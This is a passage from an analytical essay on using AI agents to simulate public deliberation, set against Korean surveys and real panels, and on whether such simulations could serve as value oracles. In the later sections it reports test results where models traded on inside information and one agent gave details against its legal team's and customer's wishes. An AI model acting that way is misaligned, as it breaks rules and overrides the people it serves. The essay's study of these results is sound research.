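| Climate adaptation against energy transition | 70 | 99 |
| Renewable energy against recycling technology | 51 | 25 |
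| More childcare against a better curriculum | 58 | 93 |
| Tax benefits against cash for families | 56 | 1 |
| Easier housing loans against reserved housing | 53 | 95 |

The average gap is 32 points, and on three questions the simulated majority is the opposite of the real one. On tax benefits, only one of the 120 agents in the 20 rooms ended up in favour, compared with 56% of Koreans. Rerunning those rooms would almost always give the same verdict, so its decision fragility would be close to zero even though it doesn't match public opinion.

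The surveys recorded what people thought before any deliberation, and a real debate might have moved them as well. That could explain the gap between a simulated debate and a survey on any single question. It is less convincing as an explanation of the whole table, because Koreans would have to become nearly unanimous on four or five policies on which they now split by between 53 to 47 and 70 to 30. The Shin-Kori panel did deliberate, and it did not become nearly unanimous.

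When all six agents in a GPT-6-luna room initially preferred a better curriculum, all six ended up preferring more childcare, although there were at most four such rooms. Starting positions persisted in some cases. On renewable energy, GPT-6-luna rooms that started unanimously in favour ended with an average of 6.0 agents in favour, compared with 2.3 in rooms that started unanimously against.

People seem to depend more on where they start, at least in the music market. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, an experiment with 12,207 participants, the researchers secretly inverted the songs' apparent popularity partway through, so that unpopular songs looked like hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Nobody has run the matching experiment with human deliberations, which would seat six people who already agree and test whether they all change their minds. Few people would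 expect that to happen in every group.

### Too much agreement, or too little

Shao examined how often a group ends in complete agreement, rather than which side wins. The replay of human groups on the Wason card puzzle used DeepSeek-V4-Flash in an ordinary chat mode and a reasoning mode, and agents could speak or pass on every turn.

The human results depended heavily on the scoring method. About 20% of participants never posted a message, and the original data carry forward a silent person's last recorded selection. One silent member with an old answer can therefore keep a group from being scored as unanimous.

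| How the human groups were scored | Groups | Full consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Last recorded selection of every member | 100 | 24.0% |
| Answers that members actually submitted | 98 | 52.0% |
| Only members who posted a message | 100 | 57.0% |
| Only groups in which everyone posted | 45 | 51.1% |

In the 45 groups where everyone posted, the simulated groups reached full consensus 85.2% of the time in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode, 34 and 44 points above the human rate. Scoring by submitted answers gives nearly the same gaps. The scoring method Shao preregistered gives gaps of 62 and 72 points. Shao adopted the fairer comparisons after seeing the results, which would normally be suspicious, but here the change made the effect smaller. The smaller gaps are still far too large to be due to chance.

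The simulated groups agreed too much in both modes, but for different reasons. When Shao hid the other agents' messages, full consensus fell from 87% to 31% in chat mode but only from 100% to 91% in reasoning mode. The agreement in chat mode therefore came mostly from conversation. In reasoning mode, the agents abandoned their participants' answers and solved the puzzle, so they agreed without needing to talk. Shao then replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern", which made the familiar solution harder to recognise. The reasoning groups still reached consensus 98.7% of the time, but 74.0% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer, up from 12.0%.

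Jang and colleagues' agents mostly shared a leaning, while Shao's began from the differing answers of real people. Only one in 100 of Shao's groups was unanimous at the start, so there was more disagreement for conversation to reduce. This may be why the strong effect of conversation in chat mode seems to contradict the results from the sealed monologues.

Telling agents to defend their assigned answer reduced consensus in chat mode from 98.7% to 81.7%. Repeating the answer to them on every turn did not reduce consensus further. Silence was also hard to imitate. The agents could pass, but only 0.2% of them never spoke.

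In a small test on a question without a correct answer, however, simulated groups converged less than real ones. Five groups in a Japanese classroom, 20 people in all, discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring. Those who had looked for a job and those who hadn't started with quite different opinions, and discussion closed about three quarters of the gap. The simulated groups closed only about a third as much of it as the people did, or about two thirds as much when the agents were reminded of their opinions on every turn. Shao ran each version only once and treats the result as descriptive. Still, simulated groups may agree too little on questions of value, so it may be a mistake to correct all of them for excess agreement.

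### Simulated people who resemble one another

Much of the problem arises before the deliberation begins, because the simulated participants are too alike. Jang and colleagues gave their personas three questions from the environmental survey in the original format, where people pick their first and second choices from eight or nine options. They then counted how often two people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same two options.

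| Question | Options | Koreans | GPT-6-sol | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving environmental problems | 9 | 3.7% | 46.3% | 50.8% |
| Climate strategy | 8 | 5.3% | 46.7% | 92.9% |
| Climate technology | 8 | 7.6% | 46.9% | 60.5% |

Choosing two of nine options gives 36 possible pairs, so two people who picked at random would match 2.8% of the time. Koreans with the same demographic profile matched only slightly more often, at 3.7%, so age, sex, education and region are weak predictors of which environmental policies a person will choose. Real respondents used all 36 pairs, while GPT-6-sol's 640 personas used 19 and GPT-4.1-mini's used 11. Each persona also had its own life story, so the models had plenty of information to tell them apart.

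When simulated groups do differ, they often differ in the wrong direction. Across 110 comparisons of demographic groups on all eight questions, GPT-6-sol's personas matched the direction of the real difference in 49 and reversed it in 51. In the survey, for instance, 53% of people aged 60 and over favoured penalties, against 49% of those under 30, but the oldest personas were the least in favour of any age group, at 32%. By contrast, the agents ordered groups well in the nuclear poll, perhaps because those records included each person's party. Simulated opinion also differed from real opinion outside Korea. With 256 American personas, 97 to 100% of GPT-6-sol's answers were on one side for three of five questions where the public's split ranged from about 60–40 to 70–30.

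In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) use the term "average persona" for a model's tendency to favour common views over rare ones. They attribute it to training, which rewards a model for predicting the most likely text. In one experiment they cite, players guess a number and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average guess. GPT-4 produced the same popular guesses as people (33, 50 and 66) but far fewer of the guesses in between. The average of simulated responses can therefore look right even when their spread is wrong.

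Researchers often don't check whether simulated results vary as much as human ones. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 prominent simulation papers from 2023 to 2025. In fourteen, the researchers compared their results with human data. All fourteen teams compared averages, but only nine looked at variance, and seven of those found less variance than in people. None of the 21 teams claimed to match the human spread. The sample is small, and Wu and colleagues chose the papers partly by citation count.

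Similarity between agents can make a simulation's results vary too little or too much between runs. When the agents share a strong leaning, they reach the same verdict each time. When they are nearly undecided, they tend to move together, towards one side on some runs and the other side on others. By the formula for correlated votes, the average vote of six agents whose votes have a correlation of 0.7 has 4.5 times the variance of the average vote of six independent people. A simulated public can therefore vary too little on questions that divide real people and too much on the few where the model is nearly undecided. Averaged over many questions, its overall rate of disagreement between runs might still be similar to that of real groups.

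### What a human benchmark can settle

A comparison with people can show that a simulation is wrong. The Shin-Kori replay shows this for six models, whose gaps from the real panel after the debate are larger than sampling error in either the agents or the panel. But such a comparison can't show how much a real panel's result would vary. Jang and colleagues' intervals allow for the chance selection of the panel's 471 members, but no one has repeated the three days with a second panel. Its members might have influenced each other and reached a different result, as happened with the songs.

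Mock juries may also be a poor benchmark if the researcher wants to know how real juries behave. Lorimer points out that the Scottish mock juries convicted far less often than real ones, which convicted in 47% of rape cases and 66% of cases of attempted murder and serious assault in 2018–19. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the study's films used evidence meant to be finely balanced. But Scottish Legal News' *New research finds jurors do not subscribe to rape myths* reports research from University College London that also casts doubt on mock juries as a proxy for real ones. If volunteers who watch a film differ from jurors in court, a simulation that matched the volunteers perfectly would differ from real jurors in the same way.

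A match with real groups also does not show that the verdict is good, since those groups can be wrong too. In Shao's data, 13 of the 100 human groups agreed on a wrong answer.

A useful human benchmark also requires many participants. A researcher can cheaply run enough simulations to estimate almost exactly how often they reach each verdict, so most of the error in the comparison comes from the human groups. Near an even split, detecting a 20-percentage-point difference takes about 49 human groups, or 294 people in groups of six, and detecting a 10-point difference takes about 196 groups. The researcher would need that many groups for every kind of question, because the simulation's error on one kind may not carry over to another. In Shao's two tasks, the errors were in opposite directions.

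## Simulated people as a source of values

A comparison with real people can show whether a simulated public resembles an actual one. The task is harder for proposals that define people's values as what they would want if they had learned more and thought longer, because no survey or panel can record that. Some recent proposals would have AI agents play the people in this imagined process of reflection.

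### Values defined by idealized reflection

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) asked what goal a very powerful AI should pursue. He starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box B Fred's volition, because Fred would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was. Extrapolation means working out a person's volition from what they currently know and want.

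Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this to all of humanity. It is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, limits the AI to what most people, extrapolated this way, would predictably want in common.

The condition that people develop together makes CEV a kind of simulated deliberation. Yudkowsky did not want to extrapolate the person someone would become alone in a padded cell, so the procedure has to model how people influence one another. He used three rough measures of how far to trust the result:

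- Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. If there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, depending on events that nobody can foresee, your volition about bananas has spread.
- Muddle is how far the wish contradicts itself. Someone who would refuse a banana if offered one, and complain if not, is muddled.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree after an explanation. At a medium distance, he would need a long education first, and at a long distance he could not understand the wish at all.

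Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave options open where humanity's course is unpredictable, and wait for people to decide. If the whole extrapolation proved too chaotic, he wanted it to call a programmer or shut itself down in a controlled way rather than guess.

Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a procedure that finds the right goal instead of specifying the goal itself. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, wanted a definition of such a procedure precise enough to write down. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes it, his procedure takes a mathematical model of one human brain, gives it an environment in which to reflect on the good for centuries, and adopts whatever goal it settles on. Nobody can run this procedure, but it has a definite answer, as does the question of how many primes are below 2^(2^100). Christiano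 did not consider it an adequate solution, but claimed it was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

If the procedure is a fixed computation, it gives the same answer every time it is run. But that answer may still depend on whose brain the designer models and what environment the designer simulates around it.

### Proposals that use simulated agents

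Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, start from contractualism, the view that the right principles are those that people would agree to under fair conditions. Bringing everyone together to negotiate is usually impossible, so they suggest cheaper substitutes. In one of them, virtual bargaining, an AI system models the interests of each affected person and simulates the negotiation. They measure the quality of an arrangement x by the product of everyone's gains:

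∏ Δu_i(x)

Δu_i(x) is what person i gains from x compared with having no agreement. Suppose plan X gives each of two neighbours a gain of 4, for a product of 16, and plan Y gives them 9 and 2, for a product of 18, so the system picks Y. If another run estimates the second neighbour's gain from Y at 1.5, the product falls to 13.5 and the system picks X.

Levine and colleagues propose that the system choose the procedure with the highest expected benefit after accounting for the resources it uses. A simple rule is enough in some cases, a simulated bargain is worth the computation in others, and new disputes that need a definitive agreement may call for real people. They describe the substitutes for real people as approximations. This is a weaker claim than calling them a value oracle, because a researcher can sometimes check an approximation against a real negotiation.

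*Democracy-in-Silico* (2025) tests whether electoral systems, constitutions and deliberation protocols can keep a society of AI agents aligned. The agents have personas, and they deliberate and pass laws for their society. Here the researchers hope the results are sensitive to the design, because they want to know which institutions work.

*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) uses formally structured arguments and produces its verdict in one step, without discussion. In practice, system designers would usually have to set the weight of each value or infer it from the context.

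### The argument from variance

Run-to-run variation gives a simple argument against using any such procedure as a value oracle:

1. If a procedure states what people value, its verdict should not change when only morally irrelevant features of the input change.
2. The seed, the speaking order and the choice between equivalent wordings are morally irrelevant.
3. The verdicts of simulated deliberations change with these features.
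4. So a single verdict does not state what anyone values.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, defend a version of the opening premise for AI agents. They argue that, whatever values we want an agent to follow, its decisions have to stay the same while the morally relevant features stay the same, and respond when those features change.

This is too strict if taken literally. A bathroom scale gives slightly different readings depending on where you stand, but it still measures your weight. A reasonable requirement is that irrelevant features should seldom change the verdict. Suppose a question has two options, and on 60% of runs a simulation picks the one people really favour. Someone with no prior opinion who sees one run should be 60% confident in its verdict. If the simulation were right on 95% of runs, they could be 95% confident. So the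 argument shows only that a single verdict on a contested question is weak evidence.

The random seed is clearly morally irrelevant. Speaking order affects real meetings too, but nobody thinks a policy becomes better because its supporters spoke first. Wording is more debatable, since rephrasing can change the emphasis. Who takes part is morally relevant because people have different values, but it is irrelevant which six personas a program happens to draw from the same census.

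There is strong evidence that verdicts depend on irrelevant features, but only for some questions. Shimao and colleagues' simulated immigration committees with roles often reached different verdicts when rerun with the same setup. Libert and colleagues tested the effect of wording on nine recent models, each acting alone, using three dilemmas such as whether to stop a chemical leak without the manager's approval. They presented each dilemma in five wordings at five levels of stakes, and gave the models every combination 100 times at temperature 0.7.

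In the worst case, rewording a dilemma changed how often a model took the action by 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points on at least one dilemma. These are the largest gaps among many comparisons, so typical ones are smaller, but with 100 runs per wording, they are too large to be rerun noise. On lopsided questions, simulated groups often reach the same verdict every time, so the argument from variance doesn't apply there.

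The argument also applies to real people. Two groups of six randomly chosen Koreans would often vote differently on penalties, so one small group's verdict is a poor measure of public opinion. But a citizens' assembly has other claims to authority, because its members are real, can be held to account and can refuse to sign the result. A simulated assembly has none of these, so its authority depends entirely on how well it reflects what people think.

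### Choosing among runs

When verdicts vary, whoever runs the simulation can choose one. A verdict with probability p turns up at least once in R runs with probability

1 − (1 − p)^R

If a simulated deliberation has a 0.3 probability of reaching a given verdict, there is a 97% chance that the verdict will appear at least once in ten independent runs. For a verdict with a probability of 0.05, the chance is still 40%. A ministry that wanted a particular recommendation could rerun the deliberation until it appeared, then publish the unedited transcript of that run.

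This can happen without any dishonesty. Suppose a researcher expects option A, which wins 30% of runs, while option B wins the other 70%. When a run ends with B, the transcript looks odd to her half the time, and she reruns it. She therefore accepts 30% of runs as A and 35% as B. Her final verdict is A 46% of the time (0.30 / 0.65), although she never deliberately rejected a run because of its verdict.

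If a researcher announces one seed before anyone has run the design, she can no longer choose among runs. But the verdict is still arbitrary, because 30% of seeds lead to A and 70% to B. Two researchers who each announced a different seed in advance would get different verdicts 42% of the time, even if neither did anything wrong.

Yudkowsky joked about this problem in 2004, writing that you might become ruler of Australia depending on the program's random seeds. He offered to choose the seeds by rolling thirteen dice. A public dice roll would at least be fair, and a lottery is a reasonable way to choose between two options if they are equally good. But then the fairness of the lottery justifies the choice, and the simulated discussion adds nothing.

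### Averaging over runs

Running the deliberation many times and reporting how often each option wins reduces the noise from reruns. Fixing the number of runs in advance and publishing the full tally also makes it harder for the researcher to select a favorable result. But the tally describes only one design, and another design may produce a very different tally.

Libert and colleagues show this for temperature. They gave seven models an existing test in which an AI agent managing investments can trade on inside information. With 300 runs at each setting, DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and in 53.3% at 0.6. Both averages are precise, but nothing about the model's values determines which temperature is right. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B almost never broke the rules at any temperature.

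A researcher could also average over designs, but someone then has to choose and weight them. In this invented example, two models each simulate a public, with and without a line reminding agents of their starting position. Each design runs 50 times, and the table shows the percentage of runs that end in favour of each proposal.

| Design | Free school meals | Road tolls | Longer pub hours |
|---|---|---|---|
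| Model 1, no reminder | 96 | 98 | 62 |
| Model 1, reminder | 94 | 96 | 48 |
| Model 2, no reminder | 98 | 4 | 54 |
| Model 2, reminder | 92 | 10 | 44 |
| Average | 95 | 52 | 52 |

Road tolls and pub hours have the same average for different reasons. The two models are each almost certain about tolls but disagree with each other, while neither has a firm view on pub hours. The 52% for tolls also depends on which models the researcher included. Adding a third model that behaves just like Model 2 would lower the average to 37% and reverse the majority. Near-identical drafts cause the same problem for a mediator that uses the Borda count. When averaging across models, there is no obvious rule that would fix it, because nobody knows how to count distinct models.

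### Acting only where designs agree

A more cautious researcher would report a verdict only when the designs agree, following Yudkowsky's advice to hold back where spread is large. In the example, the researcher could accept an option only if it wins at least 44 of the 50 runs under every design, and otherwise abstain. If an option wins exactly 44 runs, the 95% interval for its true share of wins is 76% to 94%, so the rule requires good evidence that the share is above three quarters under every design.

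Free school meals pass, with 46 to 49 wins under each design. Pub hours fail under every design. Road tolls fail because the two models meet the threshold in opposite directions. Extra runs would not change this, so the researcher would have to find out why the models differ and whether either resembles the public.

The rule can fail an option even when its true share is high. An option whose true share is 95% under all four designs passes 95% of the time. If the share is 90%, it passes only 35% of the time with four designs and 7% with ten. Someone who wants to prevent a decision can therefore add designs until the rule abstains. Abstaining favors the existing policy by leaving it in place.

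Yudkowsky's rules were less symmetrical. He would require more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thought that this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying it. In the example, a researcher could demand 44 wins out of 50 under every design to adopt a policy, and let 44 wins against it under any one design count as a warning. Road tolls would then carry a warning and pub hours would not. (In the same essay, Yudkowsky also had second thoughts about making these rules part of the starting procedure, because a requirement for broad agreement could make it too hard to replace bad initial rules.)

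In the Shin-Kori replays, a researcher who acted whenever all six models agreed would have recommended halting construction, the opposite of the real panel's choice. If she had also included the versions with the one-line reminder, most of which favoured resuming, she would have abstained. An abstention rule misses any mistake that all the tested designs share.

### Reliability and validity

Averages and abstention rules concern reliability, which is how far repeated runs and equivalent designs give the same verdict. Validity is whether the verdict is right about whatever it claims to report. The two can come apart in every combination:

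| | Right about the public | Wrong about the public |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeatable** | GPT-6-sol's rooms nearly always prefer climate adaptation, and so do 70% of Koreans | GPT-6-sol's rooms nearly always prefer cash for families, but 56% of Koreans prefer tax benefits |
| **Not repeatable** | Six randomly chosen Koreans vote on penalties without discussion | GPT-4.1-mini's replay of the reactor poll ends with 49% for resuming, against 59% on the real panel |

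The climate verdict is right about which side has the majority, but the rooms wrongly put that side's support at 99%. Groups of six simulated Koreans often reach the wrong result, but their votes average out at the true 54% over many groups, so running more groups solves the problem. The replay is about ten points off, and more runs can't correct that. Its result is also so close to an even split that a rerun could easily reverse the majority.

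Simulated runs alone can't distinguish the verdict on climate from the verdict on family support, because nearly all runs agree in both cases. Agreement among several models is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose each model is right about the public's majority on 70% of questions. If their errors were independent, the odds that six agreeing models were right would be about 161 to 1. If they all shared the same bias, the odds would be 7 to 3, the same as for a single model. The true odds are probably somewhere in between, and the reactor poll suggests that they can be close to 7 to 3.

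Libert and colleagues' results show the same for single agents. In one scenario, a customer asks a financial company's agent what data it collects. The agent may answer, but its instructions discourage this and tell it to link to the privacy policy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered almost every time, while Kimi K2.6 withheld the answer 85 to 90% of the time. Although they made opposite choices, both models were consistent, and they got the two highest overall scores in this scenario.

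Libert and colleagues also wrote versions with an agreed right answer, in which every party wanted the same thing and the agent had permission to do it. Claude picked the agreed option only about 72% of the time across these versions, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In some transcripts it insisted on giving details after the legal team had said that they contained errors and the customer had asked for the link. Researchers could test simulated publics in a similar way by mixing in questions on which real people are known to be nearly unanimous and checking that the simulation gets them right. Failing this test would be a clear warning, though passing it would not prove that the simulation is right about contested questions.

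The standard of validity also depends on the claim. Jang and colleagues distinguish a descriptive standard, under which agents should deliberate as people do, from a normative one, under which the discussion should be balanced, inclusive and responsive to reasons. Researchers can test the descriptive claim against real deliberations. They can't test a claim about what people would want on ideal reflection in this way, and Yudkowsky's notion of distance explains why. At a short distance, a researcher can show people the verdict with its reasons and ask whether they agree. At a medium distance, people would need years of education before they could judge it, and at a long distance their answer would not be useful evidence.

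Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and allow or stop it, but he worried about letting people from the past veto the future. An American from 1800 might have been horrified by the America of 2000, partly because of changes we now regard as progress. A person's rejection or approval of a distant verdict is therefore hard to interpret.

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) responds to this difficulty with a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules. Almost any set of goals needs these, and researchers can already check some of them against facts, which they can't do with the output of CEV. The standard would overrule even an extrapolated wish to be deceived, but it leaves most political questions open, including the choice between penalties and voluntary efforts.

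### Whether better simulators would help

Much of the variation comes from current technology, and software can already remove the part due to rounding. The remaining sources are wording and design, and it is less clear that larger models handle these better. None of the models that Libert and colleagues tested, which include some of the leading systems of early 2026, behaved consistently in all three scenarios.

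They consider two explanations. A model may have a stable underlying policy that surface features distort, in which case training it to ignore wording could help. Or there may be no underlying policy, because a model that predicts the next token always responds to the surface of the text, in which case only limits on how people use it would help. Their data fit both. Even if the first explanation is right, training would recover the model's own policy, so the simulated answers could become consistent without being evidence of what Koreans think.

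A perfect simulator would not remove all the variation either, because people themselves would vary. Yudkowsky imagined parallel versions of one person, Fred, whose lives diverge by chance and who each study for years before designing an AI. He thought they would probably design different ones.

### If reflection has no single endpoint

A more radical reply is that the verdicts may vary because there is no single answer for an oracle to find. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the view that what is valuable for you is whatever an idealized version of you would value. He raises three problems. The first is circularity: someone has to choose the process of idealization, and it is hard to choose without relying on the values it is supposed to reveal. The second is indeterminacy, since different reasonable processes may give different answers. The third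 is passivity, because treating your values as something to look up can hide that you also have to decide what to care about. Carlsmith doubts that an idealized self can be a privileged standard of value without strong assumptions about how people's reflection would turn out. He thinks people can instead choose how much authority to give to the outputs of various processes.

Others reject the idea that humanity has a common endpoint. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) denies that our ethics rests on a shared human core, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. In an online discussion, *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, one contributor argues that the further we extrapolate people's wishes, the harder those wishes become to reconcile. Another would find the common ground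 before extrapolating.

The order of voting and reflection can matter even in a small group. Suppose two of three people oppose a tax, and one of the opponents would change her mind on reflection. If they vote first, the group opposes the tax and any further reflection starts from that position, but if each person reflects before voting, the group supports it. Both procedures are reasonable, so there are two answers to what the group would want on reflection.

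Yudkowsky accepted that there might be several self-consistent endpoints, and he did not much mind which one humanity reached as long as it was a good place to live. That is reasonable if every endpoint is far better than the present. It is less reassuring in ordinary politics, where penalties and voluntary efforts burden different people, and those who lose will want a better reason than a random draw.

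Variation in current simulations can't show that human reflection has no endpoint. When a verdict changes because the model gave two tokens nearly equal probability, people might still converge. Evidence about people would have to come from real groups, such as several panels that study the same question separately. If human reflection does have many endpoints, an accurate oracle would have to report a range of verdicts with the probability of each, and that range would need checking against real groups just as a single verdict does.

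### Arguments for people to judge

Simulated deliberations may be more useful as a source of arguments than of verdicts. *OmouAI* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a person discusses a policy with simulated stakeholders, experts and devil's advocates. Several personas argue their own cases because a single model tends to agree with its user. The system puts everyone's arguments into a shared representation of the debate, where the user can challenge, add or revise them.

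Variation helps for this purpose, and the formula that makes selection dangerous works in the researcher's favour. If a worthwhile argument comes up in 10% of runs, a single run will probably miss it, but 20 runs will find it 88% of the time. It doesn't matter much which seed produced the argument, because people can judge it on its merits. This also fits Yudkowsky's advice for people acting on behalf of a friend, Fred, which is to treat Fred's disagreement as final if he has heard the argument.

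Running the simulation more times won't uncover arguments that the model never produces. GPT-6-sol's personas gave a much narrower range of answers on environmental policy than real Koreans did, so their arguments may be just as narrow. Some arguments will also be persuasive but false, so someone should fact-check them before a panel reads them.

The simulated verdict can also influence a decision without anyone noticing. If a panel learns that 80% of the simulated citizens found an argument convincing, its members may defer to that number, so the organisers should leave such tallies out. Vasileiou and colleagues' system also uses a policy's effect on the goals at stake as an indicator for a recommendation, which a user might adopt without reading the arguments behind it.

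Researchers could test this use fairly easily. They could list the arguments that came up in a real citizens' panel, run the simulation on the same question without including the list, and count how many of those arguments appear in its output. They could then show the panel's members the simulated arguments that were not on the list and ask which ones they wish they had heard. A simulation could do well on both tests even if its verdicts were no better than chance.
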